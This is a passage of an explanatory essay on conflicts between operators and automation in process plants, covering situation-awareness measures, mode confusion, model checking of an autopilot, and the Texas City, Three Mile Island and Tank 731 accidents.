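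Human readings are probably less exact than machine readings. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* rates human observation as low in precision and machine observation as high. Wen accepts that people read less accurately but argues that their errors are small compared with the faults. That is true for a gap of 30 cm but not for a limit of 1 cm.

### The simulated operator

The "operator" in these simulations is a controller with only a proportional term. It reads the gauge continuously and acts on every reading, whereas a person may be called away or suspect that the gauge is blocked. To represent a misunderstanding, Wen raises the controller's gain, the number that sets how strongly it reacts, from 0.2 to 1. A real operator who misunderstands the plant is more likely to have the wrong explanation for what is happening than to react with the wrong strength. The simulations therefore show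 how two control formulas behave when they receive different readings, and we can learn little about people from them.

Real operators also don't supply a continuous reading. Someone may check the sight glass once an hour and report a number by radio. Between those reports $x_H$ is unknown, and any change in the calculated gap comes from the transmitter alone. The operator's interpretation of the level is even harder to record. Questionnaires and questions asked during a task can reveal it, but not second by second.

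In the simulation, the operator and the controller both move the valve at once until it breaks. In most plants, the switch between automatic and manual prevents this, but operators and automation can still work against each other indirectly by changing the same setpoint. Wen also lists cyberattack as a cause, since false data sent to a controller can create the same gap as a faulty sensor.

One of Wen's equations has a related problem. It derives the observation difference by passing the action difference through the vessel model, as if the controller's action produced one level and the operator's action another. But the vessel has only one oil level at any moment, even if the controller and operator call for different valve openings.

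Wen acknowledges many of these limits. The thesis calls its models "illustrative", notes that they handle a single variable in a simplified process, and says that human-machine conflict needs empirical study in several industries. Wen's overview also calls it debatable to express human observation, interpretation and action as values of a process variable at all, because people do not observe or decide that way.

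None of this affects the basic idea of subtracting one reading from another and warning when they diverge. The deviation alarm that the French chemical plant added after its hydrogen chloride leak does this without any probability or severity formula. However, such an alarm compares two instruments, so nobody has to guess what the operator is thinking.

### Evidence from people

No published study seems to have tested the method with plant operators. Wen and Khan extended it in 2024 with a model for resolving conflicts. In their 2026 review, Matthews and colleagues cite that work among analyses based on control theory. They doubt that a focus on control inputs can capture conflicts of judgment, in which both sides have reasons for their view. *Managing the unexpected* uses data on how control-room operators behave, but to predict whether they will respond correctly to alarms.

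Researchers in other fields have measured conflict with real people. Action conflict is easier to measure in a car than in a refinery, because driver and automation can both turn the same steering wheel and sensors can record the force each applies. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) measured this conflict in partially automated driving. The more the two forces conflicted, the less people felt that the vehicle understood them. There was no evidence that conflict affected how well they felt they understood the vehicle, or their sense of working together. In one of the two control modes, an exploratory analysis linked more conflict with a stronger feeling of having sufficient control. A driver who pushes against the automation and gets their way might well feel in control, although the study did not set out to test this.

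*Human-machine plan conflict and conflict resolution in a visual search task* (2025) reports two experiments in which people searched for targets with an automated aid. When conflicts occurred, participants reported a higher mental load, performed worse and rated the aid lower. This supports the view that conflict is harmful, at least in a search task, but doesn't show that the harm is proportional to the size of the gap.

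*InSight-R* (2025), a study of human error at control interfaces, gives a reason to doubt any such fixed relation. It looked at conflicts between how designers built an interface and how people used it. Such conflicts could add to mental load and slow people down without causing an error, and some errors came from fatigue, stress or inattention rather than the design. These conflicts differ from Wen's, but they raise the same difficulty for a score that treats a larger gap as a worse outcome.

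A proper test would need a training simulator and working operators. The researchers could introduce faults, ask the operators at intervals what they think the level is and where they want the valve, and check whether the gap predicts trouble earlier than the ordinary alarms. An operator who has to report the level every minute will watch it more closely than usual, so some of the runs would have to omit the questions.

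## Situation awareness: knowing what the process is doing

Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in the process, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Researchers studying it have developed ways to find out what operators think a plant is doing. The concept is popular in accident investigation, but some human error researchers want investigators to stop using it.

### Three levels in a filling tank

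In the best-known account, *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), the human factors researcher Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Suppose a tank is 60% full, the inflow is adding 20 percentage points an hour and the outlet valve is shut. Perception is reading these three values. Comprehension is putting them together to understand that the tank is filling and nothing is leaving. Projection is working out that the tank will be full in two hours.

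An operator can succeed at one level and fail at the next, for example by reading all three values but never combining them. Errors also carry into the higher levels, so if one of those values is wrong, even careful reasoning will produce a wrong forecast.

Endsley, quoted in Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness*, uses "situation awareness" only for a state of knowledge and calls the work of reaching that state "situation assessment". Attention is part of that work, and Endsley treats attention and working memory as limits on awareness, but an operator can attend closely to a false reading and be badly wrong about the tank. Situation awareness also differs from workload, which is how much the job demands, because someone on a quiet shift can still miss a closed valve. It differs from general knowledge of the plant too, because an operator with twenty years of experience with a tank may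 not know how full it is this morning. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, strongly endorses the concept but separates it from decision and action, so an operator may know that the tank will overflow and still choose badly.

Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Neville Stanton argue that researchers should study what the whole system knows, including its equipment, rather than what one person knows. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015) summarise this view as distributed situation awareness in *Situation awareness*, an editorial introducing a journal debate on the concept. In *The Role of Situation Awareness in Accidents of Large-scale Technological Systems*, Naderpour, Nazir and Lu explain that, on this view, each team member has a different part of the picture of the plant, and the parts must be compatible. A field operator may know that a hand valve is shut, while a logbook in another building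 records that the tank downstream is full.

The theory makes more sense as a claim about where information is and whether it reaches the person who needs it, since it is odd to call a logbook aware of anything. This reading is useful for process plants, where operators work in different places and on different shifts.

### Freezing, probing and self-rating

Endsley's measure is the *Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)* (1988). Researchers run a simulation, freeze it at moments the operator cannot predict and blank the screens. They then ask the operator questions at all three levels of awareness, such as what the tank level is, whether more liquid is entering than leaving, and when the level will reach the alarm. They score the answers against the simulator's record of what was happening.

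Because the screens are blank, the method partly tests memory. An operator who doesn't remember a pressure but knows where to find it will score badly. Researchers also have to choose the questions in advance. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, whom Carsten and Vanderhaegen quote, think it is futile to try to determine the most important contents of situation awareness, because the meaning of any data depends on the context.

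In the situation present assessment method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the screens stay on. The researcher asks whether the operator is ready for a question, then asks it and times the answer. A quick, correct answer suggests the operator knows the value or knows where to look. A slow response to the "ready" prompt suggests high workload. However, a question about the outlet valve may draw the operator's attention to it. An operator can also quickly read a false value from a display that is wrong.

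The situation awareness rating technique (SART) asks operators to rate themselves, usually after the task. The standard version has ten items, each scored from 1 to 7, and combines them as

$$SA = U - (D - S)$$

Here $U$ is understanding, the sum of three items on the quantity and quality of the information and the operator's familiarity with the situation. $D$ is the demand on attention, the sum of three items on how unstable, complex and variable the situation is. $S$ is the supply of attention, the sum of four items on alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare capacity. Scores range from −14 to 46.

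This formula does not include the actual state of the plant. An operator who believes a false level reading might give ratings that add up to 18 for understanding, 9 for demand and 20 for supply, for a fairly high score of 18 − (9 − 20) = 29. An operator who begins to suspect the reading would probably report lower understanding and higher demand, so their score would fall as their awareness improved. SART measures how aware people feel, which is worth knowing but can differ from how aware they are.

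SAGAT can detect this error if researchers score the answers against the true state of the simulated plant, not against its displays. The two match when the instruments work correctly, but at Texas City the displayed and actual liquid levels differed by 150 feet.

### The tower at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after a month of maintenance. The unit included a 170-foot (52 m) distillation tower that separated raffinate, a flammable mixture of hydrocarbons, into light and heavy products. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's account, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), draws on 370 interviews, instrument tests and the control system's records.

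The level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower, and a reading of 100% meant a height of about 9 feet. The written procedure called for a level of 50%. Operators usually filled the tower higher because the level tended to swing during startup, and if it fell too far, the furnace heating the tower could lose flow and be damaged. In 15 of the last 19 startups, including this one, the liquid rose above the transmitter's range.

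The Night Lead Operator began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. and stopped when the transmitter read 99%. By then the liquid was at about 13 feet, above the transmitter's measuring range. The operator worked from a satellite control room near the equipment, did not record the completed steps, and left about an hour before the shift ended.

The Day Board Operator took over in the central control room shortly after 6 a.m. A one-line logbook entry recorded that the night shift had brought in "some raff to unit, to pack raff with". The colleague handing over had not filled the tower and could add little to the entry. The day operator took it to mean that only the tower contained liquid, but the night shift had also filled the heat exchangers and piping.

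A second misunderstanding followed about where the products should go. The Day Board Operator understood that heavy raffinate should not go to storage, and so closed the valve at the bottom of the tower. The outside operators thought the instruction was about light raffinate. At 9:51 a.m. the crew resumed the startup, with about 20,000 barrels a day flowing into the tower and almost nothing flowing out.

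| Time | Transmitter reading | Height implied by the reading | Actual height of liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 99% | 8.95 ft | 13 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

At 12:41 p.m. the pressure rose because the liquid was compressing the nitrogen left in the tower. The crew thought the bottom of the tower had overheated, as it had in earlier startups, so they vented gas and turned down the furnace. The Day Board Operator was also concerned that no heavy raffinate was leaving and began to open the outlet valve at 12:42, but liquid did not start to flow out until 12:59.

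This was the right thing to do, but by then it made matters worse for a time. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed, so the contents of the tower heated faster and expanded. The liquid level kept rising even though the amount of liquid in the tower was falling. At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled into the pipe at the top.

The weight of liquid in that pipe helped force open three relief valves, which discharged into a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum's high-level alarm also failed, and the Day Board Operator noticed that it had not sounded and kept treating the problem as trapped gas. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded at 1:20 p.m., killing 15 people and injuring 180. All 15 were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet from the drum.

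### What the operator had to go on

The transmitter worked by weighing a metal body hanging in the liquid. The higher the liquid, the more it buoys up the body and the less the body seems to weigh. Once the body is completely submerged, the reading changes only with the liquid's density, even if the level keeps rising.

In tests after the accident, the submerged transmitter read 100% in a liquid 0.705 times as dense as water. At about 300°F, the temperature at the base of the tower, the raffinate was only about 0.55 times as dense as water, which is why the screen showed 78% (0.55 / 0.705) at 1:04 p.m. The reading had fallen all morning because the liquid was getting hotter and less dense, and it would have fallen the same way whether the level was 20 feet or 150. The transmitter's calibration data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower handled a different liquid.

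The operator also expected the level to fall, because in earlier startups it had dropped as liquid moved from the tower into the surrounding equipment. It was not clear from the logbook entry that this equipment was already full.

Two high-level alarms might have shown the operators that the level was too high. The alarm that used the transmitter's signal sounded at 3:09 a.m., and somebody on the night shift acknowledged it. It stayed in the alarm state until the explosion, but startups had set it off so often that this meant little to the operators. The other alarm had its own switch and should have sounded at 7.9 feet, but its parts were worn and misaligned, and it never sounded. The Day Board Operator did not know the height at which it should have sounded, and took its silence as confirmation that the level was falling.

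Nobody could check the tower level by eye, because the sight glass had been too dirty to read for years. Operators had reported the sight glass and the transmitter before the startup, but supervisors had put off the transmitter repair for lack of time. For the same reason, a supervisor told technicians the day before the explosion to stop testing critical alarms. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the operator "truly had no functional and accurate measure of tower level".

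The flow readings were more informative. The tower held 154,800 gallons when full, or about 910 gallons per foot of height. A feed of 20,000 barrels a day is 35,000 gallons an hour, enough to raise the level by about 38 feet an hour. At that rate, a level of 13 feet at 9:51 would reach 67 feet by 11:16, which matches the investigators' figure.

The outflow meter was also wrong, showing about 4,100 barrels a day through a closed valve. But even someone who believed that figure would have calculated a level of more than 50 feet. So the control system contained enough information to show that the level reading could not be right. However, it displayed the inflow and outflow on different screens and did not calculate the balance between them. BP had not trained its operators to calculate it, and the startup procedure did not require them to.

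The operator was also running two other units, and BP estimated that running all three took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in normal operation, when none was starting up. The only supervisor on shift with experience of the unit left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody equally qualified took over. The operator had worked 29 consecutive 12-hour days on five to six hours of sleep a night, and the investigators judged that fatigue had probably impaired the crew's reasoning. They found no good evidence that phone calls or a safety meeting in the control room had distracted the operator.

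### Did the operator lose awareness?

The level reading was already wrong when the operator first looked at it, so the operator never knew that morning how much liquid was in the tower. It is therefore odd to say that the operator "lost" situation awareness.

The operator and the instruments were in false agreement about the level. The transmitter reading was falling, the operator believed the level was falling, and the hardwired alarm stayed silent. The operator would probably have answered a SPAM question about the level promptly, with 78%, and might well have given a high self-rating on SART.

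Despite the false agreement, there was an observation conflict, because the operator knew that the outlet valve was shut while the screen showed liquid leaving through it. The operator's action also differed from what the level controller would have done. The procedure called for the controller to be in automatic with a setpoint of 50%. The false reading never fell below 78% before the overflow, so a controller in automatic would have opened the outlet valve and drained the tower. With the valve closed by hand, the screen did not show this difference. The operator would have had a reason to override the controller anyway, having understood that heavy raffinate had nowhere to go.

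The display made it impossible to perceive the tower's true level. Even a perfectly calibrated transmitter could not have shown 158 feet, although its reading would have stayed at 100%. That might have been enough to alert the operator, who believed the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range. Comprehension was still possible from the flows, but it required a tired operator running three units to combine numbers from separate screens in a calculation nobody had taught them. The case is best described as false agreement about the level, in a control room that made the mistake very hard to discover.

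The distributed view explains the handover better than Endsley's levels do. The night shift knew that the surrounding equipment was full, the storage area's logbook recorded that a heavy raffinate tank was filling up, and the outside operators had their own understanding of the routing. No one put this information together. But better communication alone would not have revealed the most important fact, the height of the liquid, because no person knew it and no instrument showed it.

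### A cause, or another name for the accident?

The best-known criticism of this kind of explanation is Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel's *Human factors and folk models* (2004). They use "folk model" to mean a common-sense explanation that sounds scientific. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into things people can measure, that no evidence could prove them false, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. Their main example was complacency, but Carsten and Vanderhaegen report that they also criticised lack of situation awareness as a folk model. The reasoning is circular because it attributes the operator's error to poor awareness, and the evidence for poor awareness is that same error.

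Hindsight makes the circular reasoning easy to miss. An investigator knows that the tower held 158 feet of liquid, compares this with what the operator believed, and calls the difference a loss of awareness. The difference then looks like a failure inside the operator. In the 2015 debate, Dekker also objected on moral grounds that the term belongs to a culture that blames individuals and ignores defects in the system.

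Naderpour and colleagues come close to doing what Dekker objects to. They write that the Texas City operator "could not maintain good SA", although they also mention the failed instruments and alarms. Their classification of awareness errors, which follows Endsley's levels, begins with "data not available", meaning that a design or equipment failure kept the data from the operator. They count this as a failure to perceive information correctly. The "perception errors" in the French accident records had the same problem.

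Naderpour and colleagues cite an analysis of offshore drilling accidents that linked more than 40% of them to situation awareness. It classified 67% of the awareness errors as errors of perception, 20% as comprehension and 13% as projection. We can't tell whether these figures reflect human errors or instrument failures without knowing how many of the perception errors came from missing or false data.

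Endsley replied that situation awareness is a valid and distinct concept, that it helps designers find what is wrong with a system, and that using it does not imply blaming the operator. In a longer paper, *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley argues that critics of the model have misread it.

The reply to the charge of circularity is strongest where researchers have measured awareness, and it succeeds for simulator studies. If researchers freeze a simulation and question operators before anything has gone wrong, the score does not depend on the outcome. Operators with poor scores could then do just as well as the others, so the claim that awareness matters could be refuted.

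Nobody measures an operator's situation awareness during an accident, so "the operator lost situation awareness" adds nothing to "the operator did not know that the tower was overfull". The first phrase also suggests a lapse that the evidence from Texas City doesn't support. Investigators would do better to leave it out and say what the operator believed and why.

Dekker and Hollnagel propose instead to put less weight on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. Some of the best evidence from Texas City is of this kind. The control system's records of 19 startups show that overfilling the tower was normal practice and that managers had let it continue for years. The danger of this is clear without a theory of awareness.

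But performance alone would explain only part of the accident. The record shows that the operator closed the outlet valve, but investigators learned only from interviews that the operator understood this to be an instruction. When the operator opened the valve at 12:42 p.m., they still believed the level was about 8 feet, although the record alone would suggest they had realised the tower was too full. These beliefs are part of the explanation, even though investigators have to reconstruct them from the memories of people who by then knew the outcome.

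## Mental models of the plant and of its automation

The board operator at Texas City expected the tower level to fall during startup because it had fallen in earlier startups, so the falling reading looked right. Expectations like this come from a mental model, a person's working idea of how the plant or its automation behaves, used to explain and predict. Operators need such models because the screens never show everything, but a wrong model can lead them to misread instruments that are working correctly.

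### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads and try out actions on it. Philip Johnson-Laird later used the idea to explain reasoning. Someone who hears that a pump is upstream of a valve, and the valve upstream of a tank, pictures the three in a row and sees that the pump is upstream of the tank, without needing rules of logic.

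Donald Norman applied the idea of mental models to devices and distinguished the designer's account of a device from the user's beliefs about it. Users' models tend to be incomplete and unstable, and some contain superstitions, such as pressing a calculator's clear key several times to be safe. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial operators, argued that they think about a plant at several levels. An operator can think of the same outlet valve as protection for the compressor, as one side of a balance between inflow and outflow, or as a piece of metal that might stick.

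Andersson distinguishes long-term knowledge of a system from a mental model, which a person builds in working memory for the task at hand. An operator may know that foam distorts level readings but still leave foam out of the model they build for a particular task.

### Three models of one separator

An operator has a model of the process, for example that more oil from the wells raises the level in the separator. The operator also has a model of the automation, for example that the controller opens the outlet valve when the level rises. The automation has a built-in model of the process, which for the separator includes the oil density set in the level transmitter.

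If a new well starts to deliver oil that is lighter than this setting, an operator who knows about the well will think that the true level is higher than the reading. This is an observation conflict, because the operator's model of the process differs from the built-in one. If the operator does not know about the well, both models contain the same error and there is false agreement.

Another operator knows about the lighter oil but thinks the controller corrects for density automatically, as the one on the next separator does. The operator's model of the automation therefore differs from the process model built into it. The operator expects the valve to open further, but the controller does not move it. This is an action conflict, and the operator may not notice it for some time.

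An operator's model of the plant can also clash with their model of its automation. Someone who thinks that the level is falling, and that the controller closes the valve when it falls, will be puzzled to see the valve opening. This clash is between the operator's own beliefs, but it is often how they discover a conflict with the automation. It can also lead them to change the wrong model, by deciding that the level must be rising when they have in fact misunderstood the controller.

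### Modes

Many automatic systems respond differently to the same input depending on their mode. Suppose the flow controller on the separator's outlet has manual, automatic and cascade modes. In cascade mode, the level controller sets the target flow and raises it as the vessel fills.

When an operator enters a target flow of 40 m³ an hour, the result depends on the controller's mode. In automatic, the valve moves until the flow reaches 40. In manual, the valve stays where it is. In cascade, the level controller soon replaces the 40 with a value it calculates.

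*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode while the device is in another. It treats the error as a joint breakdown because the user must have lost track of the mode and the device must give the same input different meanings in different modes. Mode confusion is the mistaken belief behind such an error. It can also lead to an automation surprise, in which the automation does something the operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Surprises can have other causes, such as knowing the mode but misunderstanding what it does.

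Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied these problems in airline pilots using flight management systems. The title of one of their papers is a pilot's question: "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" A pilot might ask this because advanced automation can change mode without pilot input. Woods also calls much new technology "clumsy" because its extra demands tend to fall at the busiest moments.

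*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* attributes mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the system behaves in it, and being unable to predict what comes next. A large "CASCADE" label helps operators identify the mode, but if they don't know what cascade does, it doesn't help them understand the system's behavior or predict what comes next.

### The aircraft that climbed past its altitude

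*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) develops a way to find such mismatches by computer. It starts from an incident in a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators.

A captain had set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. The "altitude capture" function was armed, so the autopilot would stop the climb at the set altitude. Shortly after 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched itself into a mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode, and with capture disarmed, nothing remained to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign of the change had been a small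 display window going blank.

Rushby describes the autopilot as a state machine, a list of possible states and the rules for moving between them. Two variables are enough, one for which of four climb modes is active and one for whether capture is armed. The description can omit speeds and exact altitudes because only mode changes matter.

A second state machine represents what a pilot might reasonably believe. Its only variable is whether the aircraft will stop at the set altitude. Pressing the capture button turns this variable on or off, and reaching the altitude turns it off. Getting close to the altitude does not change it.

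The two machines agree as long as the following condition holds:

$$\text{pilot expects a stop} \iff (\text{capture armed}) \ \text{or} \ (\text{levelling-off mode active})$$

A program called Murφ then applies the rules in every possible order and checks the condition after each step. In 0.24 seconds it found a violation with the same sequence of events that occurred in the simulator: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects a rate of climb.

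The repair was harder than the diagnosis. Two other researchers had suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. When Rushby made this change, the search found a new surprise, because telling the autopilot to hold its present altitude now also disarmed capture. Rushby undid that part of the repair, and the search found another surprise. A pilot who pressed the capture button a second time during levelling off would expect to cancel the capture, but the aircraft would level off anyway. The two machines agreed in all seven reachable states only after Rushby made the button do nothing in that mode.

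Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that flips the pilot's belief at random, which produced many errors. Rushby then added a light that was on exactly when capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. With the repaired autopilot, the pilot's belief was correct after each of the pilot's own actions. The check works because the light shows the actual state. If a light shows only the last command, a pilot who checks it every time can still end up with a false belief every time.

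### The same search on a plant controller

The method is easy to apply to the flow controller on the separator. Suppose that, as a sensible precaution, its designers made it switch from cascade to automatic and hold the last target flow if the signal from the level controller fails. The operator has a simpler model, in which the mode changes only when the operator changes it.

| Event | Actual mode | Mode the operator assumes | Outlet flow the operator expects | Actual outlet flow |
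|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator selects cascade | Cascade | Cascade | Follows the level | Follows the level |
| Level signal fails | Automatic | Cascade | Follows the level | Stays at the last target |
| Level signal returns | Automatic | Cascade | Follows the level | Stays at the last target |
| More oil arrives | Automatic | Cascade | Increases | Stays at the last target, so the level rises |

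Three actual modes and three assumed modes give nine combinations. In three of these the modes match, as they do whenever the operator selects a mode. A failed signal produces the only mismatch the search finds, in which the actual mode is automatic but the operator assumes cascade. Reaching it takes at least two events. The other five combinations cannot occur under these rules.

An obvious repair, having the controller return to cascade when the signal comes back, makes a new mismatch possible. An operator who has noticed the drop to automatic may set a target flow by hand. When the signal returns, the controller switches to cascade and overwrites that target, while the operator assumes it is still in automatic.

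The example also shows a weakness in Rushby's test of the forgetful pilot, which checked the pilot's beliefs only after the pilot acted. A board operator may get into trouble by doing nothing while waiting for the outlet flow to increase on its own. For a process plant, the check should also cover mode changes that the automation makes by itself.

Such a search is good at finding traps in a design, but a clean result shows only that one assumed operator will not fall into them. The operator's mental model is assumed rather than measured, and Rushby did not know whether the autopilot model matched the real autopilot. The method also leaves out attention and the difficulty of recalling the right model under pressure. Rushby (2016), in *Marktoberdorf NATO Summer School 2016, Lecture 4*, still described the exact nature of mental models as a topic of debate. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in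 *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined the search with simulation so that each could compensate for the other's limitations.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Water in a closed loop, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling, carried heat away from the reactor. A tank called the pressuriser, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, kept that pressure steady.

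After the feedwater was lost, pressure in the loop rose. A relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened automatically, and the reactor shut down. When the pressure had fallen far enough, the control system sent the valve a signal to close, and a light on the control panel went out. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the device that operated the valve had electric power, not whether the valve was open. The valve had stuck open, and coolant kept escaping for more than two hours.

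About two minutes into the accident, the pressure was so low that emergency pumps automatically began to inject water. Meanwhile, the water level in the pressuriser was rising. The operators had no instrument that showed the water level in the reactor itself, and they had been trained to judge the amount of water in the loop from the pressuriser level. They had also been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without its cushion of steam they could no longer control the pressure. Less than five minutes after the accident began, they cut the injection back sharply.

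The level reading was correct, but the operators still took it as a measure of the water in the whole loop, which it no longer was. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the loop began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, towards the open valve, so the level there rose while the loop as a whole was losing water. Eventually the top of the core was uncovered, and about half the core melted. The emergency pumps would very probably have kept the core covered if the operators had left them alone.

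| Step | Operators | Automatic system | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Thought it had closed | Had sent the signal to close and did not measure the position | False agreement |
| High level, low pressure | Thought there was too much water | Treated low pressure as a sign of lost coolant | Interpretation conflict |
| Injection | Cut it back | Had started it at full flow | Action conflict |

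There was no observation conflict over the valve, because no signal in the control system contradicted the light. Other evidence existed, such as a high temperature in the pipe downstream of the valve. But the valve had leaked for some time before the accident, so the operators were used to high readings there and could attribute this one to the leak.

The engineers who built the injection system decided that low pressure should count as a loss of coolant, and its automatic response was built on that interpretation. In this accident, their interpretation was right and the operators' was wrong. The procedures gave no guidance on overriding injection that had started automatically.

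The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident. But it traced those actions to poor training, confusing procedures, the design of the control room and a failure to learn from earlier events. The training simulator could not reproduce a rising pressuriser level together with falling pressure. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the injection. That plant was running at low power, the operators closed off the leak after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was not damaged. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors called for clearer instructions to operators, but these never reached Three Mile Island.

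The Davis-Besse incident is strong evidence against blaming the individuals. When two crews at different plants make the same mistake in the same situation, the most likely cause is something they share, and these crews had the same training and the same type of reactor.

### The tank that filled through a "closed" valve

Nearly thirty years later, a refinery operator faced a very similar problem. In *STAMP-Based Analysis of SBS Tank 731 Overflow Accident*, Leveson, Stringfellow and Thomas reconstructed what the operator could have known at each step. Their analysis, published as MIT course material, relies on the company's accident report and its answers to some questions.

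The tank held sulphuric acid containing dissolved sulphur dioxide, a toxic gas. At 8:33 a.m. the board operator tried to open a control valve to send more acid to the tank. The flow meter showed no flow, so the board operator asked a field operator to check the hand valves. The field operator found them open, worked them back and forth, heard a clunk, and suggested another try. The board operator opened the control valve again for about two minutes. The meter still showed no flow, and at 9:25 the board operator commanded the valve to close.

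The flow meter was broken. The company calculated that acid began to flow between 9:11 and 9:25 and continued after the command to close the valve, possibly because the valve had stuck open. The valve had no position sensor, so operators in the control room could see only that the command had been sent.

| Time | Actual level | What the operator had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 9:11 | 7.2 ft | No flow on the meter |
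| 9:25 | 7.7 ft | No flow, valve commanded closed, no alarm at 7.5 ft |
| 9:37 | 8.5 ft | No flow, valve commanded closed, high-level alarm |
| 9:50 | Overflowing | Alarm disabled, another unit needing attention |

The alarm at 7.5 feet failed to sound because its transmitter was faulty. It had been erratic since January 2006, nobody had written a work order for it until July 2008, and the repair had lasted less than two weeks. The operator didn't know any of this, so the alarm's silence seemed to confirm that the tank was not filling. When the working alarm sounded at 8.5 feet, the operator thought liquid was "tickling" the sensor and switched the alarm off about a minute and a half later. Sulphur dioxide escaped from the spilled acid, and exposed workers reported burning in their eyes, noses, throats and lungs.

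The company's report said the operator should have been able to tell from the evidence that the tank was filling. Leveson and colleagues reply that most of the evidence indicated it was not, and they are clearly right about the valve and the flow. Until 9:37, almost everything on the screen matched the operator's mistaken belief that the tank was not filling.

However, Leveson and colleagues go a little too far in the operator's defence when they think the operator had no reason to call up the trend of readings from the second level transmitter. That transmitter was working and had set off the alarm, which was a reason to check its readings. The screen did not show the trend by default, but the operator could have called it up and seen the level climbing by 0.8 feet in the 12 minutes after the valve had supposedly closed.

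The "tickling" explanation doesn't fit their reconstruction very well either. In that reconstruction, the operator believed the level was still 7.2 feet, and liquid at 7.2 feet cannot touch a sensor at 8.5 feet. It could easily disturb one at 7.5 feet, so the operator may have confused the two alarms, though nobody seems to have asked whether this happened.

The operator dismissed a correct alarm because of a dead flow meter, a valve without a position sensor, a silent alarm and a hidden trend. Calling this "operator error" leaves out those reasons, which are the useful part of the explanation. *Perspectives on Human Error* observes that the search for causes tends to stop once it reaches a person close to the accident. The company's first recommendation was to reinforce the operators' duty to respond to alarms. That would have changed little, because this operator did respond, but on the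 basis of a false picture of the tank.

Leveson and colleagues recommend that safety-critical indicators show the actual state of equipment, not just the command. They also suggest an alarm for a level that rises while the valve is commanded closed, which would have exposed the false agreement well before the overflow.

### Train the operator or change the display?

After accidents like these, companies often promise better training, which can correct a wrong idea of how a plant behaves. The Three Mile Island operators needed to know that a rising pressuriser level can accompany a loss of coolant, and they could not have learned this from a valve indicator. But their training was a source of the wrong model, so more of the same training would have made things worse.

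Even a well-trained operator needs instruments to know whether a particular valve is open. At Three Mile Island, an expert on relief valves would still have seen an unlit indicator light. The expert might have trusted the light less and checked the downstream temperature sooner, but a temperature reading is a poor substitute for a position sensor.

Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. Rushby cites Javaux and Polson's suggestion that people unconsciously simplify their mental models by dropping the parts they seldom need. An operator who learned five years ago that a failed signal takes the controller out of cascade, but has never seen it happen, has probably forgotten it.

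Displays do not help when the automation acts faster than an operator can read them. The captain in the simulator had only a tenth of a second between the autopilot's change of mode and the next adjustment. The better remedy in that case is to change the mode logic so that the adjustment does no harm. Rushby's search can help with this. It could also test training, by treating the operating manual as the mental model and comparing it with the real system.

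*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) suggests that information about the process can help people judge the automation. Participants used advice from a simulated AI to decide whether to land a probe on Mars. Some first saw the weather, the satellite positions and the entry angle, while others went straight to the proposed trajectory. In one of the two studies, the advice was right only 60% of the time and failed under a condition that participants did not know about. Participants who saw the background information first made better judgments and were better at telling when the advice was wrong. All the participants were online volunteers under no time pressure, so the result may not hold for a board operator during an upset. It does fit the tank case, where a trend of the level would have helped the operator more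 than a reminder to respect alarms.

The case for better displays is stronger than the case for training when the operator is wrong about the present state of the equipment, as happened with both valves, but weaker when the operator sees the right values and misunderstands them. Both kinds of mistake occurred within five minutes at Three Mile Island, and a plant that had addressed only one of them might still have lost its reactor.

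## Alarm floods and fixation: what conflict does to attention

A better display helps only if the operator looks at it. Correct warnings can still go unread because hundreds of other alarms bury them or because the operator is absorbed in a struggle with the automation.

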